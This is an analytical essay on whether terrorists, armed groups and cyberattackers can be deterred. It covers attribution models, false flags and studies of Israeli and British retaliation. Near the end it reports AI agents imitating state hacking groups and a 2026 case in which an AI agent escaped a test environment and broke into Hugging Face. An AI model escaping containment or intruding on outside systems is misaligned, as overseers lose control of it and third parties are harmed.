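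There is somewhat better evidence that public anger can deter such groups. In 2005 Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led al-Qaida in Iraq, organised bombings in Amman that killed about 60 people, most of them Muslims. Residents of his home town called for his death. Zawahiri also rebuked him for alienating Muslims by his brutality in Iraq. Zawahiri was trying to restrain a subordinate for fear of losing support, although al-Zarqawi's own violence had caused the anger.

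Wilner also cites a report that Zawahiri called off a cyanide attack in New York because it was "not sufficiently inspiring". Wilner takes this as a sign of restraint, but Zawahiri may just have wanted a bigger attack.

Wilner returned to the idea in a chapter of *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, edited by Ouellet, D'Agata and Stewart. He conceded that the concept was "still rather fuzzy" and that very few researchers had tested it. One test was his own study with Jerry Mark Long, which examined only al-Qaida.

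### Threatening the host or sponsor

A state can also threaten the government that shelters or supports a group, to make it restrain the group. Sin calls this indirect deterrence. In the 1990s the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) attacked Turkey from bases in Syria. After Turkey massed troops on the border and threatened to invade, Syria expelled the PKK's leader, Abdullah Ocalan. Turkish authorities captured him in Kenya in 1999. The United States threatened Pakistan after September 11 to make it break with the Taliban. According to Pakistan's president at the time, Pervez Musharraf, an American official told his government to "be prepared to be bombed".

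Wilner expects such threats to work when the group depends heavily on its host, or when the host doesn't care much about the group. Syria, for example, tolerated the PKK but shared few interests with it.

The host must also be able to control the group. Pearlman and Atzili (2018) argue in *Triadic Coercion* that weak hosts are therefore harder to coerce, the reverse of what is usually assumed about opponents in conflicts between states. In the early 1950s, Israel retaliated against Egypt for attacks by Palestinians from Egyptian-controlled territory. Egypt's governments wanted to stop the attacks but lacked the police and authority in Gaza. After 1956, President Nasser had a much stronger regime and more reason to fear a war, and Egypt stopped the attacks. South Asian Voices' *Analyzing Triadic Coercion in South Asia* also finds that the host's strength mattered when India pressured Bhutan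 and Pakistan.

Suppose a threat raises the chance that a host tries to stop a group from 10% to 90%. If the host's attempts would succeed 80% of the time, the chance that it stops the group rises from 8% to 72%. If they would succeed only 10% of the time, the chance rises from 1% to 9%. In the second case, a more frightening threat can add at most one more percentage point, and bombing the host's roads and police stations may make it even less able to act. In extreme cases, the group controls the host. The Taliban took many of their policies from al-Qaida in the late 1990s, and the strategist Lawrence Freedman described Taliban-ruled Afghanistan as a "terrorist-sponsored state".

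A capable host can exploit this by pretending to be weak, since outsiders may be unable to tell whether a government cannot control a group or does not want to. Sponsors can also hide their part in an attack. Wilner considers the threat to punish any country that gives terrorists a nuclear weapon. Carrying out the threat would require tracing the material to its source, yet experts remained unsure who had supplied Libya's nuclear programme even after Libya handed over a sample of its uranium gas in 2004. The terrorists' material might also have passed through a smuggler, or been stolen from a government that had not meant to supply anyone.

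Trager and Zagorcheva think that powerful states can still deter sponsors from supporting very large attacks, because the response would also be large. They are less confident that states can deter support for small attacks. A sponsor that keeps each attack small and its own role uncertain may therefore have little to fear.

### Teaching by repetition

Classic deterrence is meant to prevent the first attack. Cumulative deterrence, which Sin traces to Doron Almog's 2004 work, assumes that a long conflict is already under way. The state defeats the group repeatedly until the group expects to lose. Each failed attack lowers the group's estimate of *s*, and each act of retaliation raises its estimate of *q*.

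A hypothetical group has succeeded in 5 of its first 10 attacks and estimates its chance of success from its record. It considers an attack worthwhile only if that chance is at least 30%. If its next seven attacks fail, its record falls to 5 out of 17, or about 29%, and it stops.

A group can also learn that attacks go unpunished. Trager and Zagorcheva note that the United States retaliated militarily for only three of about 2,400 terrorist incidents against it between 1983 and 1998. Bin Laden was also encouraged by the American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia. Wilner therefore argues that September 11 shows a failure to try deterrence, not that deterrence doesn't work on al-Qaida. After the Taliban fell, the al-Qaida theorist Abu al-Walid al-Masri called bin Laden a "catastrophic leader" for having misjudged American power. But bin Laden did not give up, and a stronger record of retaliation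 might have made him more cautious or merely more secretive.

Cumulative deterrence is hard to test. If attacks continue, a supporter can say that the group has not yet learned its lesson. If they stop, the group may have learned it, or it may have run out of bombs or be preparing a larger attack. Even if some members learn the lesson, they may die and their replacements may have to learn it again.

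### Whether this is still deterrence

Davis and Jenkins preferred to talk about "influence" rather than deterrence. Wilner calls this distinction a red herring. In his view, deterrence has always meant changing an opponent's choices by changing what it expects to gain and lose, and threats of retaliation are only one way to do that. Critics have mistaken the narrow version that dominated the nuclear age for the whole theory.

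This reply makes the theory too easy to defend. If every way of discouraging an attack counts as deterrence, of course some terrorists can be deterred, and the sceptics, who were talking about retaliation, never denied it. Even the Bush administration planned to deter the states that sponsored terrorists. Writers on cyberattack have stretched the term further. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* also includes taboos and "entanglement", where an attacker holds back because the attack would damage its own interests too.

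Trager and Zagorcheva define deterrence more strictly. A deterrence strategy must increase the losses the adversary expects from acting, offer it a better outcome if it refrains, and involve losses that the defender itself would impose in at least some circumstances. They added the last condition to separate deterrence from persuasion. The American threats to the MILF meet that condition, as do threats to financiers and host governments. Sharif's articles do not, because any loss of support came from al-Qaida's own audience.

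Scholars who accept delegitimization as a form of deterrence disagree about how to classify it. Wilner's later chapter cites some who count it as denial, because it deprives the group of support, and others who count it as punishment, because it imposes a social penalty. John Sawyer makes a more useful distinction. Discrediting al-Qaida's whole ideology mainly reduces recruitment, which weakens the group whether or not it changes its behaviour. Criticising it for killing Muslims gives it a reason to choose different targets, which is closer to deterrence.

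Sin defends the wider use of the term on practical grounds. It led researchers to divide terrorism into stages such as fundraising, recruitment and planning, and to ask what might discourage the people involved in each. But he insists that officials say exactly which behaviour they want to change and not confuse defeating a group with deterring it. Killing a bomb-maker, for example, might only lead the group to use guns.

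The distinction affects how safe a government should feel. Suppose no attack has succeeded for a year. The danger has fallen if the would-be attackers have given up, but if they are still trying and the guards keep stopping them, one mistake could let an attack through. An official who counts both cases as successful deterrence may trust deterrence too much. World Politics Review's *Use With Caution* warns that relying on deterrence is risky even where it is useful, and Elbahy would make it part of national security strategy but not its cornerstone.

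## Why anonymity weakens deterrence

A government has to know whom to punish, whether it threatens a group's members, its financiers or its host. Anonymity weakens the threat because it makes the government less likely to punish the guilty and more likely to punish the innocent. Punishing the innocent undermines deterrence because an actor that expects punishment whatever it does gains little by holding back.

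Suppose a hacker gang expects to gain 20 from breaking into a company's network and would lose 100 if punished. If it breaks in, the authorities have a 60% chance of punishing it. If it stays away, they still have a 45% chance of punishing it, because they may blame it for a break-in that never happened or that a rival gang carried out. The gang therefore expects to lose 60 from punishment if it attacks and 45 if it doesn't. Attacking adds only 15 to its expected loss, which is less than the gain of 20, so the gang attacks. If the authorities never blamed it wrongly, attacking would add 60 and the gang would stay away.

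The basic condition for deterrence then becomes

expected gain < (chance of punishment after attacking − chance of punishment after holding back) × cost of the punishment

or, in symbols,

*s* × *G* < (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *C*

The American judge Richard Posner stated this rule for criminal law, and wrote that greater accuracy "increases the returns to being innocent". Reducing the chance of wrongful punishment by ten percentage points strengthens the threat exactly as much as raising the chance of catching the guilty by ten points. In the example, the authorities could deter the gang by cutting the chance of wrongful punishment from 45% to below 40%, even if they got no better at catching it.

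### Blame for other people's attacks

Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, quotes Posner's rule and then limits it. A man can go to prison for someone else's bank robbery whether or not he robs a bank himself, so that risk cancels out when the expected punishments for robbing and not robbing are compared. Suppose other gangs' separate break-ins give the gang a 45% chance of wrongful punishment whatever it does, and each offence brings its own punishment of 100. The gang expects to lose 60 + 45 = 105 if it attacks and 45 if it doesn't, so the threat is still worth 60. Wrongful blame weakens the threat directly only if the gang would have avoided that blame by attacking. This happens when the authorities mistakenly believe a break-in occurred, or when a rival carries out an attack that the gang passed up.

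Lando accepts that indirect effects exist. Two punishments may not hurt twice as much as one. If the gang can lose its 100 only once, and the two risks are independent, attacking raises its chance of losing everything from 45% to 78%, which adds 33 to its expected loss. Lando expects such effects to be small in ordinary criminal justice, because so many people share the risk of a wrongful conviction. In a country with five murders a year for every 100,000 people, even a court that picked culprits at random would convict a very small share of innocent people. After a sophisticated cyberattack, however, there may be only a handful of plausible suspects, so each carries a large share of the suspicion.

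Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, reply that whenever a court convicts the wrong person, the real offender goes free. In their example, a 50% chance of a $50 fine deters anyone who would gain less than $25 from the crime. If mistaken identity reduces the real offender's chance of conviction to 40%, the fine deters only those who would gain less than $20. Lando had estimated this effect at about three percentage points, even on generous assumptions, but acknowledged that it could be larger when an offender deliberately frames somebody, as some hackers do by planting false evidence.

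False accusations can also make it less shameful to be accused. *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* points out that a criminal record carries less stigma when many people who have one are innocent. If a government often accused the wrong country of hacking, its accusations would presumably carry less stigma too.

### A model with several suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and cannot be sure which of them struck. The model has five steps.

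1. Chance gives at most one of the possible attackers an opportunity to strike.
2. That attacker decides whether to use it. Only the attacker knows how much it would gain. The model measures gains against the cost of suffering retaliation, which counts as 1, so the gang's gain of 20 against a punishment of 100 would be 0.2.
3. The defender does not see this decision. It sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as the target, the location of the servers and the style of the code. One possible signal is that nothing unusual has happened.
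4. The defender estimates how likely each suspect is to be guilty. It considers both how well the signal fits each suspect and how often it expects each of them to attack.
5. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. Hitting a guilty party brings it a benefit *y*, which is less than 1. Hitting an innocent party brings it *y* − 1, which is a loss.

The defender therefore retaliates when its belief that a suspect is guilty is greater than 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, for example, it must be more than 75% sure. The attacker, for its part, strikes when its gain is greater than the amount by which striking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. To find that amount, it adds up, over all the possible signals,

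(chance of the signal if it attacks − chance of the signal if nobody attacks) × chance of retaliation after that signal

This is the same subtraction as in the gang example. Only one actor has an opportunity to attack at a time, and if it holds back, no rival can attack in its place, so the only wrongful blame it risks by holding back comes from false alarms. Mistaken identity instead affects deterrence through the defender, which becomes less willing to retaliate against anyone when it doubts who is guilty.

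Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender would want to retaliate if it knew who had attacked, so they set aside the Cold War worry that it might not dare to. Their model does allow for attackers with little to lose. Such an attacker's gain from an attack can easily exceed the harm it would suffer from retaliation, in which case it attacks even if it is certain that the defender will identify it.

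### Three kinds of error

A false alarm occurs when the defender perceives an attack that did not happen. In 2018 the US Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The Democratic Party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack.

A detection failure occurs when the defender does not notice an attack. For more than a year, the Stuxnet computer worm made centrifuges malfunction at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. The Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by their own people. European security researchers eventually discovered the worm.

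Misidentification means blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998, while preparing for possible military action in Iraq, the United States found that someone was taking sensitive data from its military networks. The intrusions came from Abu Dhabi. Investigators suspected Iraq, and the government sent a strike team. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

### How one attacker shelters the others

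In the model, if one actor becomes more aggressive, all the others attack more often too. Suppose A and B are equally likely to have an opportunity to attack, and the defender retaliates once it is 75% sure who is guilty. Evidence pointing to B follows 80% of B's attacks but also 20% of A's. If A attacks at 40% of its opportunities, B can attack at up to 30% of its own before this evidence makes the defender sure enough to retaliate against B. If A doubles its rate to 80%, B can double its rate to 60%, because the defender now has more reason to suspect A, even though B hides its attacks no better than before.

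B's extra attacks then make A look less guilty. This feedback is limited because suspicion depends on how often each actor attacks compared with the others. If both double their attacks, each is at least as suspect as before. The model therefore has only one equilibrium, unlike many models of crime waves, in which criminals overwhelm the police and the same society could settle at either a high or a low level of crime.

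Baliga and colleagues conclude that a government cannot deter its adversaries one at a time. They criticise the US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy for concentrating on China and Russia. If smaller adversaries expect the United States to ignore them, they will attack more, giving China and Russia more attackers to hide among.

Groups that nobody can deter matter beyond their own attacks, because governments can pose as them. A criminal gang with nothing to lose attacks whenever it can, so a government that can pass for one draws less suspicion. Russian security agencies hacked the Democratic National Committee before the 2016 presidential election and posed as a lone Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0. The story worked at first, which would have been impossible if there were no real lone hackers.

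### When better attribution weakens deterrence

In the model, some improvements in attribution always strengthen deterrence. These are reducing false alarms, detecting more attacks and correctly identifying who carried out the additional ones, and detecting more attacks of every kind without becoming worse at telling the culprits apart. But two other kinds of improvement can increase the number of attacks.

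One is detecting more attacks that are hard to trace. In a hypothetical example, either Israel or Saudi Arabia might attack Iran, which retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked it. The table gives the chance that an attack by each country goes unnoticed, looks Israeli or looks Saudi.

| | Unnoticed | Looks Israeli | Looks Saudi |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Israeli attack, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
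| Israeli attack, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi attack, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before Iran's detection improves, Israel uses 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses 50%. An attack that looks Israeli has a 76% chance of being Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. If the two countries kept their old rates, an attack that looked Saudi would now have only a 38% chance of being Saudi. Iran therefore stops retaliating for such attacks, and Saudi Arabia begins to attack at every opportunity. This makes attacks that look Israeli more likely to be Saudi than before, so Iran stops retaliating for those as well. In the end, both countries attack whenever they can, and Iran never retaliates.

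By this reasoning, a defender would sometimes be better off not noticing attacks it can't trace. But noticing an attack also lets the defender remove the intruder and repair the damage, which the model leaves out.

The other improvement that can backfire is looking for more certainty when the evidence is already good enough. Suppose the United States retaliates against North Korea only if it is at least 50% sure of an attack. An attack leaves traces of North Korean servers 75% of the time, but the same traces appear 25% of the time without an attack. In the model, North Korea attacks in 25% of cases, so finding the traces makes the United States exactly 50% sure, which is just enough for it to retaliate.

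American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of its attacks. The United States always retaliates when they find the snippet, but they find it too rarely for this alone to deter North Korea. Server traces without the snippet are now weaker evidence, because analysts would have found the snippet in some real attacks. At the old rate of attack, such traces would mean only a 40% chance that the attack was real. The United States therefore retaliates less often when it finds only the traces, and North Korea's rate of attack rises to 33%.

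Both results hold only if the attackers know roughly what the defender can detect. A defender can only gain by improving its methods in secret. Even when better attribution leads to more attacks, it also makes retaliation more accurate, so the defender may still be better off.

### Whom to imitate

A false flag is an attack made to look like someone else's work. Baliga and colleagues extend the model by letting one attacker imitate any of the others. Other things being equal, that attacker does best to imitate an actor that attacks often, whose methods are easy to copy, and whose attacks are easy to detect and trace.

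An impostor can be safer imitating a group that investigators easily recognise, because investigators who see that group's methods are more likely to be right in blaming it. Suppose two groups each carry out ten attacks a year, and investigators correctly recognise nine of the first group's attacks and five of the second's. An impostor plans three attacks. If it imitates the first group, its attacks will be 3 of the 12 that seem to be that group's work, or 25%, but if it imitates the second, they will be 3 of 8, or 38%.

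According to American authorities, Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea through internet addresses in North Korea, which was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools against organisations in the Middle East. Because China is known for hacking, others have a similar incentive to work through Chinese computers, and this lets real Chinese hackers claim that someone is framing them. Baliga and colleagues think such doubts help explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for attacks that seemed to come from China.

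Imitating another group may also be getting easier. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could imitate five known state-linked hacking groups closely enough that investigators could plausibly mistake the imitations for the real groups.

### When to retaliate

A defender that waits until after an attack to decide whether to retaliate can no longer deter that attack, so it considers only whether the suspect is likely enough to be guilty. As a result, it retaliates too rarely after some kinds of attack. It could deter more attacks by committing itself in advance, for example through a public doctrine or standing military orders.

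In the essay *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), Baliga and colleagues explain their results to policymakers. They recommend that the government commit to retaliating more aggressively than it otherwise would when it is clear who attacked, and less aggressively when the evidence is particularly ambiguous.

An example in the 2020 paper shows why the second commitment makes sense. A defender that decides case by case retaliates half the time, whether its evidence is strong or moderate. One that can commit in advance retaliates three-quarters of the time when the evidence is strong and never when it is moderate. The firmer response to strong evidence deters attackers who have little to gain. With fewer real attacks, moderate evidence is more likely to be a false alarm, and acting on it would more often harm the innocent.

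Baliga and colleagues therefore doubt Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack that comes from their territory. The location of a server is weak evidence of who launched an attack, as the Abu Dhabi case showed. In the essay's hypothetical example, Iranian agents steal plans for a fighter jet through a server in China. The United States retaliates against China, China causes deadly blackouts around Washington, and an American missile strike then kills two dozen Chinese programmers.

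In the model, it is also best to direct extra threats at the adversaries that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. Suppose one actor would gain 0.9 from an attack and another 0.25, and the present threat is worth 0.2 against each. Raising it to 0.3 stops the second actor but not the first. The first then has one fewer suspect to hide behind. A government might therefore do more about an undeterrable gang by deterring its more cautious imitators than by threatening the gang further.

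In the model, giving the defender a stronger weapon always improves deterrence. Adding a milder one can weaken it, because a defender unsure of the culprit may use the milder weapon when it would otherwise have used the stronger one, which gives attackers less to fear. Baliga and colleagues see this as some support for the American decision in 2018 to allow nuclear retaliation for devastating cyberattacks. They acknowledge that the model leaves out some objections, such as the danger of normalizing the first use of nuclear weapons.

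In this model, attackers know how much damage retaliation would do. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies a defender that can send signals about its ability to retaliate, although nobody can verify them. It finds that these signals can sometimes deter an attacker even when attribution is imperfect.

### Punishing an interest instead of a culprit

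Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, argues that strategists have exaggerated the problem of anonymity. A coercive attacker harms its victims to make them change their behaviour, so it must tell them what change it wants. This demand reveals something the attacker values, which the victim can threaten without knowing exactly who the attacker is.

Suppose an anonymous attacker disrupts Russian networks and demands that Russia withdraw its troops from NATO's borders. Russia may not know which NATO member is responsible, but it can respond by sending more troops, which harms an interest all the members share. Trager and Zagorcheva similarly propose threatening a group's political cause when a government cannot find the group's members.

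Blagden also has an answer to false flags. If someone stages an attack to make it look as though China wanted a concession, China can publicly refuse it. The refusal is believable because China gives up a real benefit, and the victim can then shift its suspicion to the next most likely beneficiary.

Several well-known attacks support the view that anonymity is not the main obstacle to deterrence. Investigators blamed Iran for attacks on American banks in 2012 and on the Sands casino company in 2014, and North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. The United States was far stronger than either country but had not deterred them. Blagden describes the Sony attack as crude and not very damaging, and expects deterrence to work better against severe attacks because their victims are more determined to respond and fewer actors can carry them out. Deterrence's successes are also harder to count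 than its failures, because an attack that someone considered and then abandoned leaves no public record.

But punishing a shared interest also punishes innocent parties, which can weaken the threat under the difference rule. Suppose five allies share an interest, and the victim will harm it if any of them attacks, but only once, even if several of them attack. If each of the other four has an independent 20% chance of attacking, the fifth ally has a 59% chance of being punished even if it doesn't attack. Attacking would raise that to 100%, so the threat is worth only 41% of the punishment. If the victim could identify individual culprits, the threat would be worth the full punishment. However, shared punishment also gives the allies a reason to restrain one another.

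Blagden accepts that retaliating against the innocent may be unjust and create new enemies, but thinks a powerful state with enough at stake might still consider it worthwhile. For such threats to work, the state's potential attackers would still need to be few and want similar things.

### Attacks that make no demand

A thief does not need the victim to change its behaviour. Blagden concedes that the argument does not cover people who hack only for money or for fun, but is reassured that they are less likely to be able to cause mass destruction. This offers little reassurance to an AI laboratory, since someone who copies its model weights can do serious harm without destroying anything.

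Blagden thinks governments that steal secrets eventually reveal themselves by using them. China incorporated stolen data on the American F-35 fighter into its own aircraft and radar. If it stole designs for quieter submarines, a sudden improvement in its fleet would suggest the theft, and it could avoid suspicion only by not using the designs. The argument is less convincing for AI models, because a government could run a stolen model on its own computers for intelligence work or research, and outsiders might never see the results. Even if its public models suddenly improved, its own researchers might be responsible.

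Silent sabotage is also a problem for the argument. Blagden cites Stuxnet as a case where the victim could infer the attacker's interests. Once the worm came to light, Iran had good reason to suspect Israel, the United States or one of their allies. Blagden suggests that Iran retaliated against several suspects at once, striking Israel through Hizballah and Hamas, and the United States and Saudi Arabia through cyberattacks. But the worm had been damaging centrifuges for more than a year before it was discovered. The attackers wanted to slow Iran's nuclear programme, and they could do that without winning a concession or letting Iran know it had been attacked.

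If someone secretly corrupted an AI model, the laboratory's staff might spend months looking for an ordinary programming error. Even after they discovered the sabotage, they would have many suspects, because rival companies, foreign governments and people who want AI development to stop could all benefit. These suspects share little that a government could threaten.

Some attacks have no hostile interest behind them. In 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face contained the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test. The source became clear only when the two investigations connected. Asking who stood to gain would not have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, because nobody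 at OpenAI had wanted the attack. A threat of punishment could have prevented it only by making OpenAI more careful with its tests.

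## What retaliation has done to armed groups

Most research on whether punishment reduces attacks covers Israel's conflict with Palestinian groups and Britain's with the Irish Republican Army (IRA). In both, the government usually knew which organisations it was fighting. The groups were already fighting when the government punished them, so the studies measure whether fewer attacks followed, not whether punishment prevents a first attack.

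### Demolishing the homes of suicide bombers

A government can't punish a suicide bomber after the attack, but it can punish the bomber's family. During the Palestinian uprising of 2000–05, the Israeli army demolished the homes of suicide bombers and of people it accused of helping with attacks. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) compares these punitive demolitions with precautionary ones, in which the army destroyed houses because of their location, for example along the Egyptian border, regardless of what the occupants had done.

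The study used data on 628 punitive demolitions, 1,172 precautionary ones from 2004 and 2005, and the home towns of 150 suicide attackers. It examined how many attackers came from each of 16 districts in the month after a demolition there. The most violent districts had the most demolitions and the most attackers, which can make demolitions seem to cause attacks. To correct for this, the study compared each district with its own average and allowed for changes in violence from year to year.

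With these corrections, each additional punitive demolition reduced the number of suicide attackers from the district by about 6% in the following month. In a district that produced one attacker every two months, the army would have had to demolish roughly 34 houses to prevent one attack. The effect faded after the first month. Demolitions in neighbouring districts made no difference. The army applied the same policy everywhere, so people weighing the risk to their own families would be expected to respond to those demolitions too. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that potential attackers were short-sighted, or that people who regularly walked past the ruins felt humiliated and became less inclined to act.

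Each precautionary demolition, by contrast, increased the number of attackers by about 5%. These demolitions could hardly deter anyone, because a family could lose its house no matter how it behaved, and they gave people a new grievance. But the 5% estimate is much less secure. It is statistically significant only if the analysis excludes Rafah, the border town where more than half of these demolitions took place, and counts attackers by district rather than by town. It is also based on at most 28 attackers.

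Even the effect of punitive demolitions may not be due to deterrence. The army often raided a town at about the same time, and arrests could have prevented attacks by putting cell members in prison. To check this, the study excluded the 20 cases in which a demolition came within a month of an attack from the same place, and the estimate barely changed. But it had no data on where the army arrested people, and the army had to identify suspects before it could demolish their homes, so arrests remain a possible explanation. The study also covers only suicide attacks, so it can't show whether people switched to shooting.

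Some Israeli officials had more direct evidence. The general who led an army committee that opposed the demolitions told The New Republic that the committee had never found them ineffective. It objected partly on moral and public-relations grounds. Most of the security professionals wanted to continue the demolitions because families had turned in relatives who were planning attacks.

### Adding up punishments and rewards

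A single punishment may work even if a policy of punishment fails overall. Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, used a computer program to search 243,448 Reuters articles for actions by the Israeli government between June 1987 and December 2004. They and their assistants corrected the results by hand and scored each action on a scale from full concession to deadly force. They compared monthly totals of actions towards Palestinians with 1,208 Palestinian attacks, adjusting for the number of attacks in the previous four months.

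| Period | Effect of repressive acts on attacks the next month | Effect of conciliatory acts on attacks the next month |
|---|---|---|
| First uprising, 1987–93 | No clear effect | Attacks rise until about 7 acts a month, then fall |
| Oslo peace process, 1993–2000 | No clear effect | Attacks rise until about 12 acts a month, then fall |
| Second uprising, 2000–04 | About 2% more attacks per act | About 5% fewer attacks per act |

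Repression did not reduce attacks in any period. Dugan and Chenoweth conclude that governments should focus more on rewarding people for abstaining from violence, which makes restraint more attractive instead of making attacks less so. Their results for the second uprising support this, but those for the earlier periods are less encouraging than they suggest. In their equation for the first uprising, conciliation leads to fewer attacks than no conciliation only above about 15 conciliatory acts a month, and the average month had four. For the Oslo period, the threshold is about 25, and the average was ten.

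The category of repression is also very broad. It includes missile strikes, curfews, arrests, accusations and even pessimistic comments, so grouping them together could hide the effect of a useful punishment. Israel may also have acted harshly when it had warning of an attack, in which case more attacks would follow repression even if it had prevented others. Every month included at least one repressive act, so the data can't show what would have happened without any.

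### Selective and indiscriminate force

The evidence from Northern Ireland is similar. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) examines six British measures taken between 1969 and 1992. It uses a hazard model, which estimates the likelihood of a new attack given the time since the last one, and whether that likelihood changes after a given measure.

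According to a summary from the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, three British measures seem to have made attacks more likely: detaining nearly 2,000 suspects, beginning to treat jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals while making the local police responsible for security, and shooting dead three IRA members in Gibraltar. Two other measures had no apparent effect, and only Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops, seems to have reduced attacks.

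LaFree and colleagues count Motorman as support for deterrence, but the operation also deprived the IRA of places to hide weapons and prepare bombs. In July 1972 troops retook parts of Belfast and Londonderry that the group had closed to the police and army. That month was the deadliest of the conflict, so the violence might have fallen anyway. Each of the six measures took effect only once, which makes it hard to separate its effect from those of other events at the time.

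*Is Counter Terrorism Counterproductive*, a University of Maryland study of 3,328 attacks in the same years, found that five out of six government interventions increased the activity of at least one group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because when a study covers several groups, one may well become more active by chance.

Retaliation seems to have backfired most when it killed bystanders. *Counterterrorism Killings and Provisional IRA Bombings, 1970-1998* (Gill, Piazza and Horgan, 2016) found that killing only IRA members had little or no effect on the number of bombings. When civilians died as well, the IRA carried out more bombings and aimed them specifically at civilians. *Killing Range* (Gill, Horgan and colleagues, 2013) counted the deaths caused by each IRA brigade's bombs instead of the number of bombings. A brigade's bombs killed fewer people after the security forces killed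 some of its members, but more people after the security forces killed innocent Catholics in its county.

But indiscriminate force doesn't always backfire. Dugan and Chenoweth cite the political scientist Jason Lyall, who found that indiscriminate Russian violence in Chechnya reduced insurgent attacks by about 24% over three months. Russia was less constrained than Britain or Israel, which fits Kydd and Walter's view that provocation works best against moderately brutal governments, although one case isn't enough to establish it.

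### Killing leaders

The dispute over decapitation, the killing or capture of a group's leaders, is partly about what to compare. Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work* compares attempts that succeeded with attempts that failed. After a success, insurgent attacks were more likely to decrease, campaigns to end quickly, and governments to win. In a policy brief for the Belfer Center, Johnston added that there was little evidence of a violent backlash and that a group's ideology made no difference to the result.

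Jenna Jordan looked at whether groups survived and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Georgia Tech, where Jordan worked, groups collapsed only 30% of the time after losing a leader, and religious groups less than 5% of the time. Groups whose leaders survived were more likely to decline. In *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark*, Jordan argues that some organisations are resilient enough to replace the people they lose. Jordan expected al-Qaida to survive bin Laden's death.

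Governments don't choose their targets at random, though, and this could make decapitation look useless even if it works. Suppose there are 100 weak groups, each with a 60% chance of collapsing, and 100 strong ones, each with a 20% chance, and that killing a leader raises either chance by 10 percentage points. If a government kills the leaders of 80 strong groups and 20 weak ones, 38% of those groups will collapse, compared with 52% of the groups it left alone. Johnston's comparison largely avoids this problem, because whether a bomb hits its target depends partly on luck.

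The two also use different measures of success. An insurgency can become less violent without its organisation collapsing. In a roundtable in the security journal TNSR (2021) on Jordan's later book, the Islamic State expert Craig Whiteside complained that officials rely too much on decapitation but thought it could still achieve more modest aims.

Neither result shows much about deterrence, since a group that has lost its best planner may be less dangerous without being more afraid. To show deterrence, a study would have to find that the remaining leaders held back because they expected to be targeted next. Benmelech and colleagues found no consistent effect of targeted killings on Palestinian suicide attacks.

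### Why quiet is hard to interpret

A group that stops attacking may fear punishment, but it may also be unable to attack or have changed its plans. A group might be able to carry out 20 attacks a month but carry out only ten. If that number falls to five after a war, the group may be half as willing to attack as before, or it may have lost half its rockets. The difference matters to the defender because a group that has lost rockets can replace them and attack more often again, even if it fears punishment as much as before.

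The most dangerous possibility is that an armed group has changed its plans. Suppose an intelligence analyst thinks a group is equally likely to be deterred or to be secretly preparing a large attack, and expects a quiet year in either case. A quiet year should then leave the analyst's odds even, although many people would feel reassured by it.

Other facts can help distinguish between the explanations. If the group is acquiring weapons but not using them, it has not simply lost the ability to fight. If it avoids only the acts that the defender has threatened to punish, the threat is probably having some effect. Records of what its leaders told one another would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them in time to use them.

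### Hizballah after the 2006 war

In July 2006 Hizballah captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid. Israel responded with a 34-day war that killed more than 1,000 people in Lebanon and flattened parts of Dahiya, the group's stronghold in southern Beirut. Hizballah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said in a television interview in August that he would not have ordered the raid if he had known it would lead to such a war. In 2008 the Israeli general Gadi Eisenkot threatened to do to any village used to fire on Israel what Israel had done to Dahiya.

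Hizballah had a good deal to lose. It held seats in parliament, ran schools and clinics, and depended on supporters who lived in the places Israel was threatening to bomb. The border was mostly quiet for 17 years after the 2006 war, even though Hizballah's arsenal grew several times larger, to well over 100,000 rockets and missiles by most estimates in 2023. When it did retaliate, it kept its attacks small. In January 2015, after an Israeli air strike in Syria killed several of its members, it killed two Israeli soldiers near the border and then indicated that it did not want further fighting.

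This is probably the best evidence that punishment can deter an armed group, but there are other explanations. Nasrallah was speaking to Lebanese who were angry about the war, so he had reason to sound regretful. From about 2012 Hizballah was sending thousands of fighters to the civil war in Syria. Iran, which supplied many of the rockets, may have wanted to save them to discourage an attack on its nuclear programme. Israel also held back because Hizballah could bombard its cities, so the calm did not depend on Israeli threats alone.

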